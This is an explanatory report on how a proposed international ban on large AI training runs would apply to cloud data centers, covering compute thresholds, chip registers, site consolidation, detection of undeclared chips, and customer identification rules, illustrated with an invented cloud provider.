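# Cloud data centers as monitored sites under a ban on large-scale AI training

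## The proposed training ban and the place of cloud data centers in it

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would be much smarter than people at every kind of thinking. Some researchers want governments to ban building it until somebody knows how to do so safely. No such ban is in force. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a proposal in November 2025 for a ban that would work mainly by limiting computation. AI models tend to be more capable when developers use more computation to train them, and that computation runs on specialized chips that governments could in principle find and count. Much of the world's stock of those chips is in data centers that cloud companies run and rent out to other firms, so such a ban would depend a good deal on what happens there.

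### The call to gather the chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. If they are right, a country can't protect itself by stopping alone, because a superintelligence built elsewhere would be just as deadly. It also has little reason to trust a rival's claim to have stopped. They therefore propose, as a first step, moving all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs to places where observers from several treaty countries can monitor it.

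Nobody knows how to calculate how much computing power is dangerous, so in their book Yudkowsky and Soares propose a low limit on what people could keep outside monitored sites, about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. (A GPU is the kind of chip on which most AI runs.) Keeping nine of them in an unmonitored garage would be illegal. On the book's companion website, under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they give the same limit in terms of Nvidia's H100 chip and price nine of those at $270,000 or more. They argue that a limit set too low would cost a few people interesting projects, while one set too high would lead to everyone's death. How persuasive this is depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the second outcome is.

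### The draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team produced the detailed treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen articles and a commentary on them. Scher and colleagues rely on a weaker premise than the book does, since they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

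The draft agreement restricts training and mostly leaves inference alone. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both consist mainly of a huge number of additions and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. The draft counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimizes the parameters as training, but not writing a better prompt.

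The draft allows anyone to train a model without approval if the run uses less than 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, although the new treaty body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training (post-training) of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from running downloaded copies, but it can try to stop them from making large changes.

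These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the Strict Threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Leading developers would therefore have to stop training new general-purpose models at their usual scale, and cloud companies would lose that business. Scher and colleagues chose the thresholds partly to leave room for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same FLOP. They describe all their figures as best guesses that negotiators should revisit.

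The draft also limits hardware, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, whatever make of chip supplies it. That is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15,824 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the capacity measure in US export controls, and it multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number (989 × 16).

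Any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s is a covered chip cluster. The state with jurisdiction over it must ensure that it is in a declared site open to monitoring. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their machines, or if they work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit is double the book's, though Scher and colleagues say it may have to drop to eight.

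Two bodies would administer the ban. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. It sets policy and the budget, and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) tracks chips, coordinates the monitoring and keeps the definitions up to date from day to day. Each Council member can veto the CTB's decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the CTB's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the 16-chip limit, which would matter to data-center companies. The change holds for thirty days before it needs the Council's approval.

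### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on FLOP and the limit on chips fit together through one formula:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed here is the chip's rated maximum. Utilization is the share of that maximum a real job achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Scher and colleagues work through the case of 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, an assumption they consider realistic but on the optimistic side. Shorter numbers are quicker to process, so an H100 that manages 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers manages 1,978 trillion with 8-bit ones. The cluster's real speed is then

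16 × (1.978 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Divide 10^22 by that and the answer is about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher and takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. (Switching to 8-bit numbers earns an evader no discount. The draft counts either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.)

The owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold in a week. Reaching the prohibited threshold would take two years of continuous running, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". The qualifier is right, because a patient violator could still do it. Their assessment also assumes that algorithms don't improve. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the same capability would need only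 a ninth as much FLOP after two years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

The same formula, with the same speed and utilization, gives very different answers at the scale of a commercial data center:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
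| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The bottom rows assume too high a utilization, since utilization tends to fall as a job spreads over more chips. But even at 10% utilization instead of 50%, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would still cross the Strict Threshold in about six days, and the largest AI data centers have more than 100,000. A customer renting a small part of such a site could do in a couple of weeks the training that would take the owner of a legal private cluster two years.

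### What the law requires now

The proposed agreement does not yet bind anyone. Scher and colleagues concede in their original report that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The abstract still included that concession when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the report under the same title in conference proceedings that July.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The bill has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026, Associated Press) reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

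Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not present the bill as a law about data centers, and it lists no duty on their operators to register chips, report what customers run on them or admit inspectors. An operator could still be liable under the general prohibition, which covers any person or entity. A cloud company that built a superintelligence itself, or tried to help a customer get around the pause, would presumably face the same penalties as anyone else. These are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also create a department to monitor frontier AI systems at every stage of their lifecycle. That department might write rules for the places where developers train them, but this is a guess.

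A deeper mismatch is that Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the draft agreement sets its limits in FLOP. A company that rents out chips can count chips and hours, but it has no good way to measure capabilities, especially while a customer's model is still in training. Scher and colleagues say they would also rather limit capabilities, but chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it.

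An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), does target data centers. Introduced in March, it would halt the construction of new ones until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. This is different from monitoring what happens inside existing data centers.

### Who owns, runs and uses the chips

"The cloud" covers several business arrangements, and they divide up control of the chips differently.

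Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, are companies with very large general-purpose cloud data centers. A hyperscaler normally owns its AI chips and operates them with its own staff and software, in buildings it owns or leases. Outside customers rent capacity by the hour or on long contracts, and the company's own AI division often uses the chips too. Google, for instance, trains its Gemini models on its own chips. The same campus usually also holds many ordinary servers for non-AI work, such as storing files and running websites.

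Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They too generally own and operate the chips, but often in buildings owned by others, and a few big customers can take up most of the capacity. Some of those customers are hyperscalers. Microsoft, for example, has rented large amounts of computing from CoreWeave. In such an arrangement, the people running a job on a chip may have no contract with the company that owns the chip.

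In colocation, a landlord such as Equinix or Digital Realty supplies the building, power, cooling and guards. The tenant brings and operates its own machines, and may rent them out to others. The landlord can see how much electricity a tenant draws but ordinarily doesn't know what the machines are computing.

The draft agreement puts its main duties on states and expects the operator of each cluster to declare what its chips are doing. This is simple enough when Google trains its own model in its own building. It is harder when a neocloud leases a hall from a colocation landlord and rents the chips in it to an AI company. The landlord controls access to the building, the neocloud controls the machines, and only the AI company knows for certain what the job is. An inspector who wants to rule out a prohibited run may need cooperation from all three.

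### Why the data centers might stay where they are

In their commentary on the ban's article about gathering chips, Scher and colleagues explain that large data centers and their chips may "remain where they are, under private ownership", so long as the relevant countries monitor them. Governments need not seize the chips or move them to new state facilities. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data center, with the owners using them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a light burden because cloud customers already work that way. Existing cloud data centers could therefore be declared sites for the chips they already hold and also take in chips from smaller clusters.

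The permission for private ownership appears only in the commentary, not in the treaty text. The article on gathering chips requires covered clusters to be in declared, monitored facilities and sets no rule on who owns them. But the draft's first article allows only states that are party to the agreement to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This restriction is evidently aimed at countries outside the agreement, since the article goes on to deny them such access, and the commentary plainly provides for private owners inside member states. Read literally, though, the article excludes those owners, and a cloud company would want the wording fixed. Under the treaty text, states should also avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computer hardware. Hyperscalers commonly house the two together, and according to the commentary, separating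 them may be more trouble than it is worth.

Monitoring must show that the chips are doing only non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models. If the CTB judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance of this, the draft requires the operator to power the chips off, with inspectors or another approved method continually checking that they stay off.

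## Choosing and registering the sites

Before a government can declare its data centers, it has to know who holds AI chips and where. No public register of these chips exists. The nearest substitute is the work of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock from sales figures, company filings and satellite images.

### Who holds the chips, and where

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta run large clouds. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that capacity was in chips Google designed itself.

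| Owner | Share of AI computing, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 46% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 24% |

(The second and last rows are what remains after subtracting Epoch AI's published shares.)

Neoclouds have no row of their own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* places them under "Other", where they are probably the most important group, and names CoreWeave as the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data centers. Their share may be rising. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that neoclouds and AI labs together bought 44% of the data-center equipment that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. Their combined share of all new AI chips must be lower, since Google and Amazon also install their own chips.

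The Chinese figure covers every buyer in mainland China, so Chinese cloud companies hold less. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. A register organized by location would list chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia under Malaysia, so the narrower Chinese figure is closer to what China would declare, although China should also declare the smuggled chips.

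Counting sites is harder than counting chips. Epoch AI now covers 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. It estimates in *Methodology* that they held 46% of the world's working AI capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each own one of the next four, and the five sites together hold nearly as much capacity as all of Google did a year earlier. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the sixty largest sites in July. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI has studied closely, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, still about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

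These numbers go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace held through 2026, the chips counted in the 71% figure now make up less than a third of the world's stock. The ownership figures also don't show which country a chip is in, and they count it when the manufacturer delivers it, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

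Epoch AI's list of sites, the best public one, is least complete below 100 megawatts. Oracle's campus at Abilene, Texas, fits about 1.02 million H100-equivalents into 824 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site with the same equipment would have around 124,000. A data center could therefore be thousands of times over the draft agreement's 16-chip limit and still be missing from the list. Epoch AI added 13 sites between mid-September and early December, but its estimated coverage rose by only two percentage points.

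Half of the capacity is in perhaps a hundred very large sites, which are easy to find and belong to companies that couldn't hide them. The other half will be harder to register because it is spread over sites that nobody has counted.

### What goes into the register

An invented provider, Tarnmoor, illustrates the rules. It rents out AI chips from three places: its own campus in the United States, with 120,000 H100s; a building in Frankfurt with 6,000, where it also keeps ordinary storage and web servers; and a rented hall in Singapore with 600. For simplicity, all the chips are in standard eight-chip servers, and all three countries have joined the agreement.

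Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each state must send the Coalition Technical Body a register of its covered chip clusters, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues specify that the register must include the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the interconnects, or links between chips. Interconnects matter because a thousand chips on fast links can train one large model together much more easily than a thousand isolated ones.

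Tarnmoor would thus report only to three governments, each of which would pass its part on to the international body. The American entry alone would list 120,000 serial numbers. A company that bills customers by the hour for particular machines presumably has that list already, so the first filing seems a modest burden.

Keeping it current is more work. At the recent growth rate, the world's capacity would rise by about a third between 90-day updates, though a ban would probably slow that. The draft therefore tracks chip transfers between updates. A state must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The body must approve the transfer before it happens, and inspectors may observe it. If the chips cross a border, both states coordinate the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and have the transfer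 checked afterward. Sales between member states carry a presumption of approval, and separate rules cover every new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared site.

Broken chips stay on the register, just as working ones do, until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed under supervision and by an approved method. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise, someone could repair a chip that had been removed from the register as broken and use it unmonitored.

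The draft doesn't define a transfer or set a minimum size for one, which is a real gap for a working data center. If 2% of the chips on Tarnmoor's American campus failed each year (an assumed figure), there would be 2,400 failures a year, or six or seven a day. If returning a single failed board to the manufacturer counts as a transfer, Tarnmoor would always have about ninety returns in the 14-day wait. A sensible annex would let operators keep failed boards in a sealed store and clear them in batches with an inspector present. A swap within the same hall should need only a line in the next update.

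### Which sites stay and which move

Scher and colleagues sort sites by size in an appendix on locating and consolidating chips. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their operators can fit them with tamper-evident equipment and enough physical security to prevent chips from being removed. Otherwise, the chips must be moved elsewhere. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 must be moved into a manageable number of secure facilities. For those between 1,000 and 10,000, Scher and colleagues set a date for monitoring to begin but don't choose between converting the site and moving the chips.

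| Tarnmoor's site | H100-equivalents | Under monitoring by | Chips stay or move |
|---|---|---|---|
| US campus | 120,000 | Day 1 | Stay, if the site can be made secure |
| Frankfurt | 6,000 | Day 10 | No rule |
| Singapore | 600 | Day 100 | Move |

On the American campus, officials and international staff would arrive on the first day to make sure no chips left. Tarnmoor could keep serving customers while technicians installed cameras and seals. Moving the site would make no sense because it draws about 170 megawatts (roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads), and few other places would have that much power to spare.

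The Frankfurt data center could be converted into a monitored site, or its 6,000 chips could be moved to a larger German site. The chips need only about 8 megawatts, so a larger site might well have room for them, and inspectors would have one fewer site to staff permanently. But moving the chips would take them out of service for a time, and some could go missing on the way. Conversion seems the better default, provided the operator can secure the building, as the big sites' operators must. The technical body could still order the state to consolidate further under Article V (the article on gathering chips).

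The appendix's wording may allow Tarnmoor's 600 chips in Singapore to stay where they are. It applies its upper rule to *data centers* housing more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and its lower rule to *clusters* of fewer than 1,000. If the other tenants in Tarnmoor's building hold another 9,500, the building is a large data center that can convert, but Tarnmoor's hall is also a small cluster that must move. It would be silly to move 600 chips out of a building that already has inspectors, and the annex could prevent this by applying both rules to the whole building. If the other tenants have few chips or none, Tarnmoor's would have to go to a larger site in Singapore or perhaps in Johor, Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists two large data centers.

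The deadlines also conflict. Article V gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster. The appendix starts with the biggest sites and allows two years to find and register the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Owner reporting would fit within the 120 days, since the appendix has owners reporting all their clusters by about day 100. The remaining time is for finding the clusters that owners didn't report, but Article V requires the state to find those within 120 days too, so nearly every member would be in breach on day 121.

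Scher and colleagues also concede that moving chips could take longer than finding them, since the receiving data centers may have to build more capacity first. The simplest fix would be to keep the 120-day deadline for owners to report and set later deadlines, based on cluster size, for moving the chips and completing the search. The commentary on Article V lists a staged approach as an option, with the drawback that it gives a state more time to hide chips. That risk applies mostly to large clusters, which come first in either version.

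### Who declares a leased site

Tarnmoor owns its American campus, so it is the obvious party to report what is there. The reporting party is less clear at the Abilene campus, the second-largest AI data center in the world. Crusoe, a data-center developer, built the campus and leases it to Oracle. Oracle supplies the chips, and OpenAI runs its models on them as part of its Stargate project. The draft puts the duty to declare on the United States, which would have to pass it to one or all of the three companies. The appendix requires reports from individuals and organizations "with clusters", which could mean those that own, operate or rent them.

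Oracle is the best choice to file the declaration, because it has the purchase records and serial numbers and knows when a chip leaves the building. OpenAI knows what the chips are computing, but customers may come and go, and a customer doesn't necessarily control the machines it relies on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud company runs a developer's models for other customers, the developer may have no power to put those chips to another use. Crusoe, the landlord, knows less, but its information is still useful as a check. Its 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs at Abilene. If a landlord files a list of its tenants and the power each has contracted for, the government can compare that list with the chip owner's declaration.

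In shared buildings, the landlord's list may be the only way to find a covered cluster. If three unrelated tenants each have one eight-chip H100 server, each is under the limit of 16 chips, but together they exceed it with 24. The draft does not specify who must own the chips it counts together, so these servers would be covered, yet each tenant could believe in good faith that it has nothing to report.

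A duty on chip owners also has to cover cases where ownership is complicated. Joint ventures and outside investors own part of some AI data centers, as Epoch AI explains in its *FAQ*, and companies also pledge data centers as collateral for loans. If a lender repossessed chips after a default, that would count as a transfer, and the lender would need approval just as Tarnmoor would. Loan contracts would have to allow for this, or a lender could breach the ban as soon as it took ownership after a bankruptcy.

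A register also needs a rule for where a site ends. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometers apart. The draft has no such rule. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A register could list that park as one facility or as three, and the choice affects which size rule applies and who is responsible for a missing chip. Listing each building separately and noting which ones are linked would avoid most of these problems.

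### AI chips among ordinary servers

In Frankfurt, Tarnmoor's AI chips share a building with servers that store files and run websites. The draft's advice against such mixing exempts ancillary hardware, which would presumably cover the ordinary processors and storage that feed the AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the START I arms treaty of 1991, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites so that neither side had to distinguish missiles from space rockets. In a mixed building, an inspector must similarly establish that the racks labelled as storage are storage.

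They also make a site harder to recognize from outside. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers largely by the cooling equipment around them, but it reports that Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious external fans, can house tens of thousands of AI chips. A state that registered only buildings that look like AI data centers would miss some of these Amazon sites.

Tarnmoor could do this without emptying the building, by putting the AI chips in one locked hall with its own power meter and network connection and declaring that hall as the site. Inspectors would then need the right to check the rest of the building occasionally for AI chips. This arrangement provides most of the benefit of full separation for the cost of some walls and cabling. Full separation might be worth the cost in new buildings, where planning for it is cheap.

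### Paying the owners

Leaving chips in private hands means governments don't have to buy them. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. The 99 sites it covers have 15.7 gigawatts, so buying their hardware at its original cost would take about $400 billion. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the chips on Tarnmoor's American campus would cost $3.75 billion and those in Singapore about $19 million.

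Scher and colleagues propose compensation mainly to encourage chip owners to come forward. A government could buy the chips, or let the owner keep them and subsidize the electricity at the monitored site. It could also buy broken chips cheaply and destroy them. The proposal doesn't include compensation for the owners of buildings. When Tarnmoor's 600 chips leave Singapore, somebody would have to decide whether the landlord loses a tenant or Tarnmoor keeps paying rent for an empty hall.

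In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment may settle part of this, because it requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that consolidation might proceed on that basis, but they don't develop the idea. Whether the government owes compensation depends on what counts as a taking. If officials carry chips away and keep them, that fairly clearly counts, because the clause protects movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation for a part of their crop that it required them to hand over.

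Tarnmoor's American campus is a harder case, because the company keeps its chips and loses only some of their uses. Courts usually judge such restrictions under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A provider that could still rent out its chips for inference would probably struggle to win. One that had to power off its chips because nobody could verify their use would have a better claim, though the government would answer that it was preventing a catastrophe, not acquiring anything. Setting the payments in advance by statute would be cheaper than litigating each site.

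### How a false register would come to light

Satellite images can reveal an undeclared data center, but they can't verify how many chips a declared one holds. Suppose Tarnmoor declares only 100,000 of the 120,000 chips on its American campus. Satellites would probably not expose the discrepancy. Epoch AI finds that its estimates of a site's computing power, in megawatts, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a campus with 120,000 chips could appear to have anywhere from 86,000 to 168,000.

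Sales records are much more precise. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers know how many they delivered, and a government can compare that total with the register. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a similar discrepancy, citing press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs while Nvidia had cataloged only some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as an allegation and allows that none of them may have gone to China. Even so, a gap that large between sales records and a treaty register would justify sending inspectors.

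Customs data allows the same comparison between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The records disagree because whoever falsified one country's papers had no control over the other's.

Once inspectors are inside, they don't need to count everything. Tarnmoor's campus has 15,000 servers, and one in six is undeclared. If inspectors pick 30 at random and look up the serial numbers, the chance that all 30 are on the register is

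(5/6)^30 ≈ 0.004,

so they would catch the omission more than 99% of the time in an hour or two of work. This assumes that the hidden servers stand on the same floors as the rest. It also catches only one kind of lie. If Tarnmoor had declared all 120,000 chips and then moved 20,000 to a secret site, every server the inspectors found would be on the list. They would have to work in the other direction too, picking serial numbers from the register and asking to see the chips.

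Small clusters need different methods. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. Electricity data stops being useful at a larger cluster size than satellite images do. For Tarnmoor's 600 chips in Singapore, the practical sources of evidence would be sales records, the landlord's power bills and the people who work there. For clusters only just over the limit, governments would depend mainly on owners reporting themselves, helped by payments, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

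No one knows how much would go undetected. For its estimate of chip smuggling into China, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Mandatory reporting and supply-chain tracking under a treaty should raise that share. But sales records help foreign inspectors less when a country makes its own chips, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China.

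Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The owners of these chips and their suppliers would have good reason to leave them off a register with serial numbers, because American investigators could use it to identify the distributor that let each chip go. The owners might otherwise have no objection to declaring the chips, since China does not forbid their sale. An amnesty for past smuggling, limited to chips that the owner declares on time, would remove most of the reason to hide them.

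## Identifying the customers who rent the chips

A register shows where the chips are and who owns them, but the people most likely to break the ban may own no chips. They can rent them remotely, for an afternoon or a year. Tarnmoor, the invented provider, could have a correct record of every serial number and still not know who controls the company using 512 of its H100s. Banks have a similar problem with money launderers, so governments impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a bank to establish who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the account for.

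### What a provider would ask

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how cloud companies could do the same. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI, and Egan and Heim turned the idea into a list of duties. They argue that renting chips is easier to control than selling them, because a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time, while no government can recall a chip after export. The provider also knows how many chip-hours each customer uses, because it bills for them.

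Suppose Velden, an invented AI company with headquarters in Shenzhen, asks to rent 512 H100s in Tarnmoor's Frankfurt building for 30 days. Tarnmoor would first verify Velden's identity. It would ask for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, and check them against government registries. Egan and Heim expect this to be easy, since companies already keep these documents ready for their banks.

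A customer's owners are harder to identify. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. Tarnmoor would collect each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so whether Tarnmoor identified any of them would depend on how thoroughly it checked for substantial control. Checking American customers has also become harder than Egan and Heim expected. They anticipated a federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

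Tarnmoor would next ask what the chips are for. Egan and Heim want only a high-level answer, but under a ban Velden would need to say whether it will train a model, how many FLOP it plans to use, and whether it has the approval that the draft agreement requires above 10^22 FLOP. Tarnmoor could confirm an approval number with the authority that issued it. It could confirm much less of the rest, because providers see little of what a customer's job is doing. The answer is still worth keeping on file, because a customer that lied in writing is easier to prosecute.

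If Velden plans to rent the chips out again, Tarnmoor needs the same facts about Velden's customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate such resellers "where relevant". Under a ban, it would nearly always be relevant, because a reseller with a clean record can still rent chips to anyone. Tarnmoor's contracts could require each reseller in a chain to check its own customers and pass the results up to the company that controls the machines.

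The checks continue after the contract starts. Velden might get a new owner or keep adding chips, and a customer that said it was only running a finished model might start using the chips in a pattern typical of training. Egan and Heim want providers to monitor total use continuously and complete the full check before a customer reaches the threshold.

Providers must also be willing to refuse customers. Egan and Heim's warning signs include a name on a US sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing than the most advanced models use. Providers would report such cases to the government and keep records of the customers they refused as well as those they accepted. The records of refusals matter because a refused customer will presumably try another provider.

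Egan and Heim's account of banking suggests that customer identification rules don't work without enforcement. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce the duty and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### Two attempts at legislation

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made part of this compulsory. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did so too. They would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The rule would mostly not have covered American customers.

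The proposal's reporting duty was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump signed in January 2021. Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal, so it puts no duty on providers today.

The second attempt, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, as it controls shipments. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one.

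The House of Representatives has passed the Act, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which said on November 12 that it or something similar would probably move forward. The Act was still not law on December 4, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among upcoming legislation. Even if it becomes law, it would allow Commerce to regulate foreign access but would not create a general KYC duty for every customer.

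### The rule in force since November 2026

Commerce put BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into force on November 19, 2026, without waiting for Congress. It issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which allowed it to skip the usual public comment beforehand, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. According to a BIS press release (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

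The rule concerns customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to the listed customers. BIS decides on applications case by case. Some news summaries say the rule treats remote access as an export, but it works less directly, which may be how BIS avoids contradicting its old opinions outright.

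Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. At 15,824 per H100, the limit in H100-equivalents is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Tarnmoor's hall in Singapore has 600 H100s, or about 9.5 million TPP, so Tarnmoor could rent all of it to Velden and stay under the limit. But if Tarnmoor's software also spread Velden's jobs to Frankfurt, the two sites would presumably count as linked, and another 159 chips there would put the total over the limit.

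The rule does not make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, because BIS refers in some places to computing supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies". Under the first reading, Tarnmoor could supply 700 chips to each of a dozen Chinese companies, but under the second, supplying 400 to each of two would exceed the limit.

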